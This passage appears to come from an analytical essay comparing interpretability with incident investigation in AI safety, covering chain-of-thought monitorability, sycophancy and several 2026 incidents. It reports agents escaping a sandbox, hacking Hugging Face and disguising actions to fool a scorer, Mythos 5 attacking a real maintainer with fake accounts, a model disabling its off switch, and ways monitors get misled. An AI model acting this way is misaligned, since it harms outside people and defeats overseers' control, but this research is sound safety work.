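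Agents are harder to replay, because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another model simulate the tools' replies, and tested this on sessions from OpenAI's own staff. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with a real one mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past replies from the same tools, and read-only versions of online services.

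Outsiders can make rougher forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. OpenAI warns that old public conversations may not reveal the failures that occur in current use, partly because people who share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects.

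Even the private data contain only what people asked an earlier model to do. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will soon make requests that no stored conversation includes. Replaying a million conversations would also probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million, and Williams and colleagues themselves regard traditional tests as crucial for rare and severe dangers.

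### Less of the reasoning on the page

Testers also learn about possible failures by reading what a model writes before it acts. A plan to cheat is a warning even if the model never carries it out. This method looked fairly secure in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading models had little control over what appeared in their reasoning.

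By December the outlook was worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had been measuring the properties that let people monitor models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that this matters because developers typically have one advanced model monitor another by reviewing both its actions and its written reasoning.

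In one test, the institute measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. Models tested earlier had solved only problems estimated to take such a student 6 minutes or less.

Reading a model's chain of thought works best when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps. As the limit on what models can do without those steps rises from 6 minutes to 40, fewer tasks are that hard. The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems without written steps, but it doesn't show that the model hides anything. Performance on maths problems may also be a poor guide to how much planning a model can do without writing it down.

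The cause seems to be ordinary progress. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how OpenAI's training methods affect two things: what a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning when asked. The first improved as perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during its initial training:

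$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t)\right)$$

Here $p(w_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and $T$ is the number of words. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten words. Developers spend heavily to lower this number because doing so makes models better at nearly everything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of the same link and recommends that all the leading companies publish their figures.

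Later stages of training, including training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. Measurement can also lag behind models' abilities. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

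Some of the loss is avoidable. Cheng quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common, but features of the answers that went with cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the suspicious words would have concluded that the model was improving. In a similar run without that pressure, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning.

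Developers may also be able to recover some of what they lose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning $C$ is informative about its output $Y$, as measured by

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $H(Y)$ is how uncertain a reader would be about the output beforehand and $H(Y \mid C)$ is how uncertain the reader remains after seeing the reasoning. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, each in a different way, and monitoring improved in all three.

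That is encouraging, but a model's reasoning can perfectly predict its answer and still leave out a motive. The model might give detailed reasons for recommending one supplier over another without mentioning that it also expects the recommendation to please whoever is grading it.

### An alarm and an all-clear

If people can learn less from what models write, the case for reading the models' activations gets stronger. But Nanda argued in May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, that activations will probably never provide the reassurance that behaviour can't. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards against a deceptive AI, but came to think that people who said so were rightly demanding about behavioural tests and much too lenient about interpretability.

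Nanda's main point is that it is hard to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving people. Finding one would tell researchers something important, but if they search and find nothing, the model may be honest or they may have missed it. Their tools leave things out, and nobody has a known correct account of a model's computation to check the results against. Nanda asks how much of a model someone would have to understand before finding nothing was meaningful evidence, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough.

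Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. A tool detects deception 60% of the time when it is there and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the model is deceptive is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.01} \approx 87\%$$

An alarm from the tool would justify stopping a release. But if the tool found nothing, that would be a poor reason to go ahead, because the chance would fall only from 10% to about 4%.

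A better tool would give a more valuable all-clear, but only if people knew how often it missed things, and the 60% is the number they are least able to measure. They can plant faults in a model and count how many the tool finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Records of real failures could help. Each time a deployed model misbehaves, researchers can run their tools on it and check whether the tools would have flagged the problem before release. A few dozen such cases would be better evidence of how reliable an all-clear is than any number of planted faults, although they would include only the failures that people noticed.

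One reader suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could get round the problem by building a working copy from the parts they understood and leaving out the rest, including anything dangerous. Others replied that existing explanations cover much less than that, even for tiny pieces of a model, and that the parts people claim to understand might contain more than their labels describe.

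Nanda's conclusion applies equally to black-box methods. He doubts that any current line of research will produce safeguards with something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe caused by AI far more intelligent than people. He makes an exception for breakthroughs that large numbers of AI researchers might achieve, which he finds hard to reason about. For less powerful systems, he wants several imperfect checks, including interpretability.

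A second check adds more when it misses different cases from the first. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, and 10% if they miss the same cases. A probe can therefore help without being more accurate than a model that reads the chain of thought, as long as it catches some of what that model misses. It is more likely to do so now that chains of thought contain less information.

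Nanda later acknowledged that Amodei hadn't gone as far as calling interpretability the only path. Nanda's argument still counts against Amodei's comparison with a medical scan, because patients usually want a scan to confirm that nothing is wrong.

### Calculating a rare failure without seeing one

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get further by calculating how often a model will fail instead of searching it for faults. A very simple case shows why this could work. Imagine a network with a single unit that adds up its inputs $x$ with weights $w$ and does something disastrous if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the chance of disaster is

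$$P(w \cdot x > t) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the bell curve's cumulative probability and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the list of weights. With a length of 1 and a threshold of 6, the answer is about one in a billion. Someone who only ran the network would need about three billion clean runs to establish a limit that low. Someone who can read the weights needs one line of arithmetic.

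Real networks have many layers, and no exact formula covers them, so ARC is looking for good approximations, guided by what it calls the Matching Sampling Principle. As Winer explains it, the principle is that for any type of network, there is a way to estimate behaviour from the weights that does at least as well as running the network on samples, on average over random networks of that type. The method must never rely on assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rules out sampling the whole model, as well as sampling a neuron a hundred times and assuming it always acts that way.

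Breaking a model into simple pieces isn't enough to rule out deception, which depends on how the pieces interact. Winer points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, so someone who approved a network one neuron at a time would approve every deceptive network too. ARC wants to divide the calculation into simple parts whose errors don't tend to add up in the same direction. Cammarata found that most neurons have one main job, but a network of readable neurons could still do something that can't be seen in any one of them.

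ARC's best result so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network in which each layer feeds the next. It uses the network's weights to estimate the average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve, and it needs less computation than running the network on sampled inputs to reach the same accuracy. Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network and its error halves each time the number of samples quadruples.

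The algorithm is a long way from being a safety test. Its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, and trained weights are not random. ARC plans to address this by recording structure during training. The inputs are also random numbers rather than the requests people send to ChatGPT. Finally, the algorithm estimates an average only to within a margin $\epsilon$. If the margin is one in a thousand, the estimate can't distinguish a model that fails once in a billion uses from one that fails once in two thousand, so the margin has to be smaller than the failure rate being estimated.

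Someone also has to define a catastrophe as a mathematical function of the model's outputs or their effects. For the single unit, that meant choosing a threshold. Nobody has such a function for a model that gives medical advice or runs a company's computers. People who grade failures after the fact have a milder version of this problem.

If ARC succeeds, it will answer Nanda's objection better than a more thorough search could, because an estimate covers the whole model, including parts that nobody has examined or named. The weakness of this approach would be the estimator's errors, which could become dangerous once developers trained a model to lower the estimate. Winer says ARC still learns important lessons each time it works out an estimator for a new kind of network. It has not yet worked out one for transformers, the kind behind today's language models.

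## When a system fails, does looking inside explain why?

Unlike people who test for future failures, people who investigate a past one know what happened and only have to explain it. They can rerun the model from just before it went wrong, change one fact and see what the model does. If somebody has kept the model, they can also examine its activations.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, more flattering. The updated model also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

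The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than its expert testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday, users' complaints had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

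OpenAI's explanation concerns training. The update had added a reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up a share $w$ of the total, the two answers score

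$$\text{frank} = 0.9 - 0.5w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

and training favours the flattering answer once $w$ passes 0.375. A trial that asks whether users like the new model is a poor safeguard against this fault, because it measures much the same thing as the new reward.

OpenAI worked this out from its list of training changes, its test results and the complaints. Neither post mentions activations, and the repair didn't require them, because OpenAI went back to a model whose behaviour was already known. But OpenAI said only that the changes may have contributed, and it didn't describe retraining the model without the users' ratings to see whether the flattery went away. It promised to test for flattery before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. The new test helps only with flattery, but letting concerns block a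 launch could also help with faults that nobody has a test for, if somebody suspects them.

### 1,200 agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, some got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

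Records of what the agents did and wrote were enough to establish most of the events. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers took no payment, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

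The records also helped to explain why the agents cheated. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as any other. That is good evidence that hopeless tasks pushed agents towards cheating. Some of the effect may come from the extra time agents spend on such tasks, because agents also used the board more when they had longer to work.

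To find where the habit came from, OpenAI then reviewed written reasoning, actions and final answers from millions of earlier runs. It found that cheating and attempts to break out of bounds had both become more common over time in training runs that contributed to the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Those rewards are a plausible cause, but the company doesn't report training a similar model without them, which would confirm it.

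The two investigations disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters for prevention because better protection for the answers would remove the first motive but not the second. Both accounts depend heavily on what the agents wrote, and the agents were trying to mislead the scorer, which they believed would check their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use, so the two reports may be describing different records. The agents showed little interest in disguising their chains of thought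 and wrote openly there about deceiving the scorer, which is a reason to give the chains of thought more weight than the rest of the transcript.

In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) observes that neither report uses evidence from activations. He searched both for words such as "activation" and "interpretability" and found none. The reports' descriptions of their evidence support him. OpenAI relied on written reasoning, actions and outputs, and the outside researchers relied on transcripts and the message board. Henry also quotes the outside researchers as saying that they couldn't question the research model, and that OpenAI had told them its own staff couldn't either. OpenAI had stopped running the model on 25 July and moved the copies into restricted storage. That was sensible for a model that had just broken into another company, but it also prevents investigators from replaying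 what the model did.

Internal evidence might have helped settle the dispute over motive, but it wouldn't have been needed to stop the breach, because OpenAI's security staff already had a warning. On 27 June an alert led them to agents using internal software as a message board and a route through the network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of that software, so they took it offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

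OpenAI has since closed off routes to the internet, isolated risky tests more strictly and extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. As Henry points out, that supports reading what models write, which is different from examining their internal computations.

### Sixteen corrections

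The UK AI Security Institute discovered an incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given models internet access to see what a real attacker could do with them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

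The model had called the people it dealt with "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed that, it was mistaken about its surroundings. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August the institute didn't know to what extent the model had been mistaken.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the incident with different facts. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the harmful code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet,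 or asked it about the situation.

After about four additions, the model's output stated more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16 additions, the model still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

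A lack of information can't explain these results. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaged in "motivated reasoning", and their best evidence comes from the reasons it gave for calling the maintainer simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, from which the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI too. The effect of a piece of evidence $E$ on the odds should be

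$$\frac{P(\text{simulated}\mid E)}{P(\text{real}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{simulated})}{P(\text{real})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{simulated})}{P(E\mid\text{real})}$$

Many real programmers use AI assistants, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the file should hardly have changed the model's assessment. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one. All of them supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead, whereas ordinary mistakes would probably have supported it only some of the time. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them either.

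Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. That result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch between what the models said and what they did in just three models, including Mythos 5.

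All this evidence comes from behaviour, answers to questions and written reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that they can't easily verify what a model writes about itself, but they say they couldn't have understood the incident at all without the model's chain of thought. UK AISI's repairs didn't depend on knowing why the model acted as it did. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs its tests.

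### What the activations added

Anthropic can both question Mythos 5 and read its activations. Before assessing the institute's incident, Anthropic had investigated four others in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had given the models internet access, although they had been told they had none. In one case, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published a harmful software package, which 15 outside machines installed.

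Anthropic first tested whether the model could have recognised that the system was real. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result the original had received, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly recognised such signs about 1% of the time.

Then Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the plan. Hints that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said so from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted bounds stayed at about 45%. Only a blunt statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of replays.

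None of this required reading activations. Anthropic used its internal tools to study a narrower question, whether the model internally represented something different from what it wrote. It used two tools, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large body of text. Because the autoencoder can invent details and the lens gives only a score for a single word, Anthropic treats a result as meaningful when the two agree. The findings "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

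That is a modest result for tools that did well on planted faults. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But those methods also depend most on the model giving an honest account of itself, and they had already misled Anthropic once. In July, it said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. It later acknowledged that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. The replays did most to change that explanation. The internal evidence supported the same conclusion, but was too weak to have changed the explanation by itself.

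### Confused, or acting on purpose?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains why it matters what a model believed. Suppose a model introduces a security hole into the software used to monitor it. If it did so as part of a scheme, its developer should raise the alarm and deal with the problem thoroughly, since the model may be misbehaving in other, unnoticed ways. If it misunderstood the task, the developer should still fix the hole and take precautions, but has no reason to treat the model as an enemy. Someone who wants to halt a release or warn a government will also need evidence that can convince people who would rather carry on.

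The team thinks interpretability is better suited to explaining what went wrong than to proving a model safe. Investigators only have to compare a few explanations for one action, not rule out every fault the model might have. Explaining a failure is still hard if a model rarely misbehaves and tries to avoid detection, because its deliberate acts will look like occasional accidents.

An investigator can often test for confusion by correcting the supposed mistake. If the model then stops misbehaving, the mistake was probably the cause. For instance, a clearer instruction stopped Gemini from disabling its off switch. In another incident that Anthropic studied, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often.

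The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to excuse. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They took part because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help their peers. This was deliberate misconduct, but unlike the scheming that Amodei and Hubinger worry about, its aim was to get a good score on a test. The agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues read wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

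Mythos 5 doesn't fit either description well. It had the evidence it needed, so it wasn't simply confused, but Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing any goal beyond its assigned task or that it knew its reasoning was dishonest. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless, the word courts use for people who ignore an obvious risk without intending harm. A developer has to train the model to stop and check, and has to use monitors that don't rely on the model's own account of where it is, because supplying more facts won't fix recklessness.

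The correction test can also miss scheming, because a scheming model might recognise the correction as part of an investigation and behave well in response. Investigators would see the same result from a model that had been confused. Internal evidence would be most valuable here, since it might show whether the model had changed its view of the facts or had only noticed that someone was checking. The "weak" findings from Mythos 5 suggest that current tools can't make that distinction in a real incident.

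### A cause that researchers could turn up and down

Behavioural studies have done better in the laboratory. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the effect largely disappeared. The experiment examined only the models' behaviour, but it showed that the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the flawed code as well as the code itself.

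OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) looked for what had changed inside the model. The researchers produced the same effect with other training data, such as bad advice about health or cars. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations before and after this training and calculated, for each feature $i$,

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

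where $\bar{z}_i$ is the feature's average strength over a set of prompts. Then they took the features that had risen most and tested them by steering. One stood out. In ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it a "toxic persona" feature. When they added it to the original GPT-4o, the model began to give harmful answers. When they subtracted it from the badly trained models, those models gave fewer.

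The two steering tests support the explanation that training a model on bad answers in one narrow area teaches it to play a bad character everywhere. The feature's activation could also rise when only a small share of the training examples were bad and the model still passed OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour, so it might serve as an early warning.

But the simplest repair was further training on a few hundred harmless examples, which didn't use the feature. This restored good behaviour even when the examples concerned a different subject from the bad ones. Some reasoning models given similar training also provided a clue in their chains of thought, where they referred to a "bad boy" persona. Looking inside the model mainly contributed an explanation that covered many kinds of bad training data, and a way to check that explanation.

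The researchers knew exactly what the bad training data was and had the model from before and after, advantages that investigators of real failures often lack. The closest real case is ChatGPT's flattering update, since OpenAI had both versions and a list of the changes between them. The same subtraction might have shown whether the users' ratings had strengthened a general tendency to please people or a narrower habit of paying compliments. Neither of OpenAI's posts reports such a comparison. The Hugging Face case would be harder, but misconduct rose during training, so copies of the research model saved at different stages could show what else changed as misconduct increased.

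### From an incident to a repair that lasts

These cases suggest how the two approaches could work together. Incident study supplies a real failure, interpretability can help explain it, and incident study then provides a check in real use.

Someone has to notice an incident before anyone can explain it. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. A fourth incident, in which a model broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to find a way to abort its task, turned up there weeks later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

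Next, investigators try to reproduce the failure so they can study it repeatedly. This fails if the model is no longer available, as with OpenAI's research model, or if it recognises the replay as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Then they need more than one explanation, and the explanations must predict different things. Mythos 5 may have ignored hints that its target was real because it was biased towards finishing its task. Or it may have tended to continue with whatever it was already doing. Both would produce an attack in a replay that starts just before the attack. Anthropic looked for the second tendency by inserting a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch:

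| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder had less effect as more of the model's own activity followed it, which suggests that momentum was part of the cause. Momentum may also explain some of the attacks in the UK institute's replays, which began with the harmful code almost ready to submit. The explanations are compatible, since a model that has already committed to a course of action has more to justify.

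Internal evidence is useful at this stage if it separates explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, or suggests one that nobody had thought of. The usual mistake is to treat a readable description of the activations as a finding. A feature that becomes more active during a failure may be a cause of it, an effect, or a sign that the model has detected what it is doing. Researchers then have to change the suspected cause while leaving everything else as it was. They can steer the model, edit what it has read, or retrain it without certain data, though each of these can change more than they intend. OpenAI's persona study included this kind of causal test. The public accounts of the flattering update and the Hugging Face breach give a plausible explanation based on training, but don't report a causal test of it.

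A developer can then build a monitor, retrain the model or do both. The explanation should affect the choice, because a monitor can make the same mistake it is meant to catch. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they were also misled by the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, but extra alignment training reduced it on a test not used in that training. A developer can therefore improve a model without fully explaining the failure, but it has less reason to expect the fix to work in unfamiliar situations.

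The last step is to check whether the failure comes back. Järviniemi and colleagues turned the institute's incident into 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. So the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from better detection of tests. Suppressing the suspicion by steering, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, would be one way to find out.

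According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute also ran the scenarios on another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release and found more misconduct than in two earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code in 32% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 89% of runs, its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated. It may have attacked because it knew that nobody would get hurt, or it may use the same excuse for attacks on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did. More simulations of this kind won't show which is true, but records of real use could, if monitors can detect an attack and don't accept the model's account of it.

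## How should limited money, time and access be divided?

The practical question for a funder is what one more researcher or dollar would add to each field, which doesn't require deciding which field matters more. The answer depends partly on how many researchers and how much money each field already has. Rough estimates of these exist for interpretability, but nobody seems to have published one for incident study.

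### Counting people and dollars

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 600, twice its author's estimate for 2022. The organisations it labels "interpretability" account for 122 of them, or about a fifth. But each organisation gets only one label, so all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff count as interpretability researchers, whatever they work on. None of Google DeepMind's 30 do, even though Neel Nanda's interpretability team works there. The author guessed the figures from staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that the author keeps raising the estimates for past years, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100% higher.

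Arb Research sorted the field by topic instead in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), spending about two hours on each entry. It estimated that 50 to 100 people work on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability, 10 to 50 on lie detectors, 10 to 30 on comparing models before and after further training, and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These estimates add up to between 200 and 440 people, but the same person can appear under several headings, as Nanda does.

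Neither source has a category for incident study. Arb leaves out misuse, policy and general tests of capability. The closest category in the other count is "evals", with 100 people at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, who mostly test models rather than investigate what happened in use. The people who study incidents include database editors, staff at regulators such as NHTSA, and security teams inside AI companies. Incident study could be much smaller than interpretability or much larger, depending on whether one counts the security teams.

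The funding figures are more recent, but they don't show how much went to interpretability or to incident study either. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

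Researchers seem to be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in one year and were on track to nearly triple in the next, while the number of technical safety researchers had been growing by about 21% a year. If that is still roughly true, a new grant in one field may mostly hire people away from another, and the loss to the field they leave won't appear in anyone's budget.

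Some funders single out interpretability. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, ran a call for interpretability research that closed in May 2026. AI Forge, a programme run by two US government agencies, offers universities about $1.5 million for a year's work on interpretability, control, robustness or assurance. This is part of what the Federation of American Scientists had asked for. Manifund describes no similar call for studying incidents. The closest is a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for getting rival AI companies to inspect one another, under independent supervision, for risks such as leaks and escapes from test environments.

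Companies may soon spend more on interpretability than donors do. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff were trying to understand that summer's security breaches. That price is more than twice what Manifund expects all its funders to give in 2026, although an acquisition price isn't a research budget. Donors could reasonably leave some interpretability work to companies that want to buy it, and instead pay for public work that no company has much reason to fund. The talks also show that incidents can create demand for interpretability, which affects the calculation below.

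### Fourteen projects out of sixteen

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that interpretability attracted too many newcomers to AI safety. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course, were about interpretability. Interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as those on other safety topics. He thought people with a background in mathematics or machine learning chose interpretability because it let them use what they already knew, as he said he once had. He was less confident that too many senior researchers worked on it.

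His argument is mainly about opportunity cost. He thought that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. If a company announced that it had found deception in one of its models, he expected that ordinary prompting would have uncovered it. He wanted more people to work on attacking models, monitoring their written reasoning, answering technical questions for regulators, and explaining the risks to the public. He still wanted a "non-zero" number of interpretability researchers.

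Someone who had run the ARENA course replied that the final projects were mainly meant to teach engineering and teamwork. Participants often picked interpretability because they had spent weeks around people who worked on it, so the figure of 14 out of 16 is weak evidence about where people go afterwards. Richard Ngo objected to demanding practical uses from a young science, and did so again two years later when Google DeepMind's team changed course. But he agreed, going by Charbel-Raphaël's numbers, that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. The post quotes Evan Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception from the inside, and he answered that he considers the other methods even harder.

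Vaintrob (2025), in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, responds to the claim that interpretability is unworkable. One argument for that claim, drawn from cryptography, is that a model's weights could in principle conceal deception so well that no feasible search would find it. Vaintrob accepts this but points out that training produces a special sort of program, which may be easier to inspect. Engineers can likewise formally verify much of the software people actually write, even though no method works for every possible program. Vaintrob concludes that some fundamental interpretability research is needed, but grants that it isn't necessarily more important than coordination or black-box testing. Charbel-Raphaël could agree with nearly all of that, but neither settles how much interpretability research there should be.

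In a later review of his own post, Charbel-Raphaël said some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and steering-like methods, but he stood by his view of what the field should prioritise. Sparse autoencoders have since done worse than simpler methods on many practical tasks, which removes part of his reason for hope.

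The incidents of 2026 came to light through security alerts and transcripts, which seem to support his guess about how people would discover misbehaviour. His preferred alternative looks less secure. He gave roughly a 60% chance to a set of hypotheses under which models would do their important thinking in text that people could mostly follow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans, but the UK institute has measured newer models and found that they can do much more than older ones without writing anything down.

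### A fifth, not nothing

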